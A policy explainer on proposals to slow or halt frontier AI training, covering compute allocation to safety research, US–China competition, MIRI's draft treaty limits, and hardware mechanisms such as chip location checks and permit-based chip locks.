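The published shares of computing power are less sensitive. Anthropic's S-1 already lets readers calculate how much of its computing budget goes to serving customers. But regular reports would show competitors when a company was shifting chips into research, and the project descriptions might reveal what it was working on.

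A further difficulty is that much safety research also improves capabilities. For example, a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful. Dean and Larsen count work with both effects as capability research, which makes it harder for a company to pass off capability research as safety research. But under a 20 per cent limit, such safety work would compete with ordinary product development for chips.

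The AI Futures Project proposes instead that companies publish the code and results of whatever they count as safety research. A company that used chips set aside for safety to improve its models would then be paying for work that also benefited its competitors. Researchers might avoid safety experiments that use the company's most valuable algorithms if they had to publish everything, so the project would allow exceptions. It would start by requiring companies to spend about 5 per cent of their computing power on safety research, a share small enough to be harmless even if they spent all of it on capabilities. If this worked, the minimum would rise to 25 per cent.

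### Competitors at home and in China

According to Freedom Bunker, Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Developers could avoid losing ground to each other by slowing down together, but American competition law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and it might also prohibit them from agreeing to do less research. Amodei acknowledges that some forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. A company that only publishes how it divides its computing power runs less legal risk because it isn't making an agreement with anyone. A law that imposed the same limit on every developer would largely avoid the problem.

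Such a law wouldn't apply to Chinese companies. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that opponents of slowing down, such as David Sacks, argue that the US is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". It also estimates that the US has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China. If American developers cut capability research from 66 to 20 per cent of their compute while Chinese developers stayed at 66 per cent, the Americans would still have almost five times as much compute for capability research.

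Chinese developers also depend on American progress. They train on the answers of American models and copy methods that American companies have tested. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are 6 to 7 months behind American developers, but would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. If American progress slowed, they would have less to copy. The AI Futures Project calculates that China would need about a year to catch up if the US stopped completely, so it expects a slowdown by the US alone to gain a year at most.

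These estimates may not persuade American officials. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough and got no clear answer. She argues that anxiety about China will keep changing what counts as enough, whatever the benchmarks show.

### Disagreement about whether to slow down

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues support better measurement but aren't sure that the benefits of slowing AI development would outweigh the drawbacks, partly because governments might regulate badly. They would first define the point at which automated AI research becomes dangerous. The government would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing AI only if they passed that point. Verified disclosures would show whether companies had moved the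 resources, and the researchers recommend developing verification technology now.

Some members of the AI Futures Project think aggressive pacing would already be clearly beneficial, while others expect little or no benefit yet. All of them favour a moderate trial to gain experience.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects to Amodei's plan because it gives regulators great power without explaining how to keep them trustworthy. He adds that rules that only the largest companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. Representative Greg Casar thinks the plan is too weak. Common Dreams reports that he renewed his call for a ban on "AI too powerful for humans to control".

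## Proposals for an international halt: monitored data centres and chips that can be locked

An American limit on AI research wouldn't apply to Chinese companies, so some researchers want governments to halt frontier training everywhere at once. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) drafted a moratorium that borrowed from the treaties on nuclear and chemical weapons. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group, expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at every mental task, to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. MIRI's longer draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), contains the full text of an agreement that the United States and China would lead. Scher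 and colleagues admit that the political will for it doesn't exist yet.

### What MIRI's draft would ban

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Inspectors must approve the run first and may monitor it |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the agreement | Ban |

The ban starts at about a twentieth of GPT-4's training compute and a five-hundredth of Grok 4's. The example cluster of 100,000 H100s would use that much compute in seven hours. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above this level. People could keep using those models, but nobody could train them much further. The draft counts reinforcement learning and fine-tuning as training, so a developer couldn't avoid the limits by skipping pretraining. Officials could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving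 cars and medicine.

Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can predict which abilities a run of a given size will produce. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train today could be trained within the limit in less than six years. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods, more efficient chips, and training spread over many small sites. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors in some organisations. MIRI calls restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but sees no other way to keep the compute limit meaningful.

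### Which chips would have to move

Every group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s would have to be at a site declared to the coalition. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Using 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary, and submit a register of their locations, chip types, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. They would update it every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until officials certified its destruction. The coalition would also track new chips from the factory to a declared site.

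The Abilene data centre could stay where it is, and Oracle could still own the chips, but inspectors would have access to the buildings. A university with 100 H100s would probably have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

The largest data centres would be easy to find. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, considers a data centre hidden inside a mountain and powered by diesel generators. Running 10,000 advanced chips there would take roughly one tanker of fuel a day, and running 200,000 would take 20. Other governments would probably notice that many tankers.

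Small sites are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think governments could probably find clusters of 10,000 H100s, but are unsure about 1,000 and expect difficulty below 100. By their figures, 1,000 H100s could reach the banned 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, and 100 could do it in about four months. A run the size of Grok 4's would take 1,000 H100s about 16 years, so a government could enforce a ban on runs that large much more reliably than the draft's 10²⁴ FLOP limit. Scher and colleagues also estimate that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, and no official register lists those chips.

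### Ordering a halt and confirming it

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would handle daily operations. Before a training run of between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, the developer's government would have to give the technical body access to the code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. If the model later showed worrying abilities, the technical body could order a pause to that run or a whole class of runs until it considered them safe. A government that discovered a run above the limit would have to report and stop it.

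The draft leaves the practical details to annexes. In the simplest case, the developer would stop the job through its scheduler while inspectors watched the site's power draw and network traffic. They would have to keep watching afterwards, because the developer could resume the run from a checkpoint. If the technical body couldn't establish what a cluster was doing, the owner would have to switch it off, and inspectors would check that it stayed off.

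Inspectors can also be fooled. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly smuggled servers to China and showed inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial-number stickers. One of them allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors should therefore check that machines work as well as read their labels.

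Any member could request a challenge inspection of a suspected secret site. The country concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But the Executive Council would have to approve each inspection by consensus, so while it had only two members, either could veto an inspection of its own territory. That is a serious weakness in an agreement meant mainly to reassure two rivals about each other. To compensate, MIRI relies on the two countries' intelligence services and on whistleblowers, who would be offered asylum.

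The draft would allow members, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb a site where they had credible evidence of a forbidden project. A country that blocked an inspection would risk an attack, but members would have to decide whether to strike a nuclear power based on their own intelligence.

### Belfield's licences and the "Pause Button"

Belfield's plan would allow frontier training to continue under licence. It combines national rules, an international agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, a non-proliferation agreement for advanced chips, and a US-led partnership to develop frontier AI. According to Ansari's summary, Belfield also describes a system in which every party would have to approve a large training run cryptographically before it could begin. Any party could therefore block a run by refusing approval, and inspectors would not have to enter the data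 centre.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent training runs above a set size through limits built into chips, records of who owns each chip, and laws on production, export and licensing. The size limit would fall as algorithms improved. An expert panel could decide by how much, using broad tests of ability to measure how much less compute a new model needed to match an older one.

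One built-in limit is a cap that stops a chip after a certain number of operations. A simple cap can't distinguish training from answering customers' questions, because a chip that answers questions for long enough performs as many operations as one used for training. Somebody therefore has to decide whether the chip may continue, which requires knowing where it is and what it has been doing. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware for this isn't ready.

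### Checking where a chip is

Nvidia fuses secret keys into each H100 at the factory. A trusted server could check the chip's location by sending it a random number, having it sign the number with a secret key, and timing the answer. A signal can't travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets an answer within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. An answer from a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 17 milliseconds.

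A slow answer is much weaker evidence, because a busy network can delay the answer from a nearby chip. An owner who moved a chip could fake a fast answer only by extracting its key and leaving a device with that key near the server. Forwarding the question to the chip would take too long.

Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers could do this worldwide for less than $1 million over several years. Avellar and Grunewald rate the method as highly effective and think the US could introduce it within about a year, though it can't track chips in transit or storage. As a low-tech alternative, they suggest that a supplier ask a customer at short notice to return a randomly chosen chip, which the customer couldn't do if it had resold the chip.

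The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require advanced chips to have some form of location check before export. In December 2025, Reuters reported that Nvidia had built software that estimates a chip's location from response times. Installation was optional, so smugglers presumably wouldn't install it. Under MIRI's proposed agreement, location checks could confirm that registered chips were where their owners claimed, but they wouldn't reveal an unregistered cluster that never responded to the servers running the checks.

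### Recording what a chip does

A rival government couldn't trust the counters inside an Nvidia H100, because Nvidia designed them for finding faults and the chip's owner can access them through the firmware. A more secure design would put a second processor in a sealed enclosure with the AI chip. This processor would check every instruction and all data passing in or out, and would erase its secrets or permanently disable the chip if anyone opened the enclosure. It is still unknown how much this would slow the chip.

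A count of operations doesn't show what the chip was computing. Ansari describes a way to check this, in which the chip periodically records a hash of the model's weights (a short code that changes if the weights change). The developer keeps the full weights and training data. Inspectors later check that these files produce the recorded hashes, then repeat a small part of the training to see whether it turns one saved set of weights into the next. A hash that matched no declared run would be evidence of a secret training run.

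Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 1,000 of a site's 100,000 chips had worked on a secret run, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Repeating the computation would require the developer to reveal valuable code and data, so one proposal is to do it on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. Researchers haven't yet shown that the method is both secure and efficient enough for a frontier run.

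### The life of a permit

With offline licensing, a chip runs only while it holds a valid permit. The chip checks the permit itself, so it doesn't need a live connection to the issuer. Ansari explains a detailed design by Petrie.

**Manufacture.** The chipmaker builds thousands of small security blocks into each chip, and each block controls circuitry that the chip needs. Ten thousand blocks would use less than 1 per cent of the transistors in an H100. Every block contains the office's public key, which can check signatures but not create them. The office keeps the matching private key.

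Each block generates a random number. The owner sends these numbers to the office and states where the chips are and what they will do. If the office agrees, it issues a signed permit that contains the numbers and an allowance of work, and the owner loads the permit onto the chips.

The blocks check the permit's signature and random number, so the owner cannot reuse an old permit or copy one from another chip. The allowance then falls as the chip works.

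To renew the allowance, the owner applies again before it runs out. The office could first require a location check, a usage record or an inspection.

If no new permit arrives before the allowance reaches zero, the blocks switch off their circuitry and the chip stops working. The training job crashes, but it could resume from a checkpoint with a new permit, or on other chips that don't need one.

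The office would order a halt by ceasing to sign permits. How long the halt took would depend on the size of the allowance. After the office's last signature, the cluster could perform another 10²⁶ FLOP if permits lasted 30 days, or 3.5 × 10²⁴ if they lasted one day, which is still more than three times MIRI's limit of 10²⁴. Permits would have to last less than seven hours to keep the cluster below that limit, and a fault at the office that outlasted them would shut down every data centre that depended on it.

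In a milder version, an expired permit slows the chip to 1 per cent of its speed. The 100,000 chips would then do the work of 1,000. A run the size of Grok 4's would take them 40 years, so the slowdown would be enough to stop frontier training. It would not be enough to enforce MIRI's ban, because the chips could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 29 days.

### Who would hold the signing key

Whoever controls the private key decides which chips may run. Some proposals give the key to a single regulator, while others require signatures from all or most of a group of governments.

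| Who must sign | A thief copies one key | One holder refuses to sign | One holder loses its key |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single office | The thief can license any chip | All chips stop | All chips stop |
| Both the US and China | No effect unless the thief gets the other key too | All chips stop | All chips stop |
| Any three of five governments | No effect unless the thief gets two more keys | The other four can carry on | The other four can carry on |

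A stolen key would be hard to replace. In Petrie's design, the factory writes the public key into permanent memory, so each chip would keep accepting the thief's permits for as long as it worked. A chip could carry a spare key and an instruction for retiring the first one, but an attacker might try to misuse that instruction.

The legitimate holder could also misuse the key. A single government could license its own secret run, or refuse permits to another country during a trade dispute. Requiring both American and Chinese signatures would prevent such a secret run on locked chips, but would let each country shut down the other's AI services. MIRI mentions a similar option for discouraging withdrawal, in which each side would install kill switches in the other's clusters, but its draft doesn't require this.

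Ansari found no prototype of joint control by several governments. Nobody has settled how to protect the keys, who would choose the signatories, or what should happen when one of them doesn't answer.

### What exists and what needs new chips

| Tool | State of development in 2026 | Does it need new chips? |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | In use for export controls | No |
| Power monitoring | In use, but can't identify the job | No |
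| Location checks by response time | Possible within about a year | No, for chips like the H100 |
| Limits on the network between machines | Near-term | No |
| Proof of what a chip trained | Research | Perhaps only new firmware |
| Tamper-resistant counting of operations | Research, no working prototype | Yes |
| Permits that a government can't bypass | Research | Yes |
| Joint approval by several governments | Concept only | Probably |

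The ratings come mainly from Ansari, who points out that the tools a treaty would need most are also the least mature. He cites an estimate that secure mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough chips had them. If chipmakers started at the end of 2026, enough chips would have the mechanisms between 2032 and 2034. By then, China might make enough of its own chips to ignore a requirement to include them. Scher and colleagues think owners could retrofit existing chips faster, within one or two years, provided governments already knew where the chips were.

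Assessments of location checks appear to conflict because they cover different mechanisms. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) gives hardware-based tracking its lowest rating, meaning that not even a working prototype exists. That rating is for secure hardware features, whereas Avellar and Grunewald propose using functions that some chips already have. Those functions might be adequate against a smuggler but fail against a government with its own chip laboratory.

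Such a laboratory could probably break the protection on individual chips. Ansari doubts that it could do so for thousands, and argues that a treaty needs chips that show signs of tampering rather than chips that nobody can break into. A hidden flaw added during design or manufacture would be more dangerous, because it could affect every chip in a production run.

### Would a halt today mean switching data centres off?

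This claim rests on the lack of tools for verifying how chips are used. MIRI's draft requires owners to switch off any chips whose use the coalition can't verify, and nobody can yet verify remotely, to the standard rival governments would want, that a large cluster isn't training. Confidential computing on Nvidia's chips didn't yet work across many chips at once, according to the sources Ansari reviewed. It is much easier to check that a cluster is switched off, because the power draw of the example cluster would fall from 128 megawatts to almost nothing.

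Inspectors could let some clusters keep running but limit the connections between machines. Current training methods need much faster connections than inference does, so an owner could replace the fast network with slow cables and still serve customers. Barnett and colleagues give their highest rating for readiness to data-centre controls of this kind and to continuous monitoring by inspectors. MIRI wants people to keep access to existing AI services.

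Slow cables have two drawbacks. The largest models don't fit on one server, so serving them also requires fast connections between at least a few machines. Researchers are also learning to train models with much less communication between machines. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights over ordinary internet connections, in one case exchanging updates only every 38 minutes. Models of that size are far below frontier scale, but they can be trained with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, and the draft's lower limits would apply to them.

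The claim is therefore too strong for a whole halt, but roughly right for its first weeks. Governments would probably have to switch off the clusters built for frontier training until inspectors had arrived and owners had changed the networks. Smaller clusters that only served customers could reopen sooner. Leaving Abilene idle would cost about $49 million a day at $2 per chip-hour, and its customers would lose their service.

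Governments could avoid the problem by stopping the production of new chips instead. Barnett and colleagues consider this much easier to verify, because satellites and electricity readings can show whether a chip factory has closed. It would not stop current training runs, but they cite a forecast that the world's AI computing power would otherwise grow tenfold in two years.

### Objections

A system that can halt dangerous training can also be used for other purposes. Ansari cites warnings that oppressive governments could misuse chip registers, and that large AI companies might influence the rules to keep out competitors and academic researchers. Countries that import their chips may not accept an off-switch that another country controls. Even some of the engineers who propose such mechanisms expect governments to see fully automatic enforcement as a violation of their sovereignty.

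MIRI concedes that its proposed agreement could be abused, but argues that a few people in control of a superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. This argument depends on its view that superintelligence is both possible and fairly near. For someone who doubts either, the agreement would mean extensive surveillance of researchers and computers to prevent something that might not happen.

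The same disagreement affects the incentive to cheat. Scher and colleagues say both sides would lose a race to superintelligence, so a government that believed them would have no reason to cheat. *If Anyone Builds It* acknowledges that a government might instead see its own superintelligence as a strategic asset. North Korea left the nuclear non-proliferation treaty and built weapons despite sanctions. Under MIRI's draft, a country leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters, but a government determined to build superintelligence would be unlikely to do either.

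Ansari also cites Mueller's argument that AI computing is simply distributed computing, and that controlling it would mean controlling computers in general. This seems exaggerated while frontier runs need tens of thousands of specialised chips. It would be more convincing if training over ordinary internet connections caught up with training in data centres. MIRI's own limit of 16 H100s is also already far below the scale of frontier runs.

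Chips already sold weaken every plan that relies on locks. Their owners can decline a firmware update, and a secret project would prefer old, unlocked chips. Inspectors would therefore have to find and guard today's chips for years, even if every new one had a lock.

### The US–China dialogue

In September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, the US announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, Axios reported. According to Reuters, China's statement called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November.

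MIRI has proposed reaching an agreement in stages. In the first, the two leaders would make a joint declaration that includes a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. In the second, their officials would set up secure lines of communication and notify each other of large training runs. Negotiations on compute limits, chip registers and inspections would come third. The incident channel resembles one part of the second stage, and the announced measures stop well short of the third.

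The United States would also have to reverse its policy on chips. MIRI's draft would by default let members sell each other AI chips, as long as the coalition can track them, because access to chips is one of the main rewards for joining. Two months after the summit, the US made it harder for Chinese companies to rent AI chips abroad.
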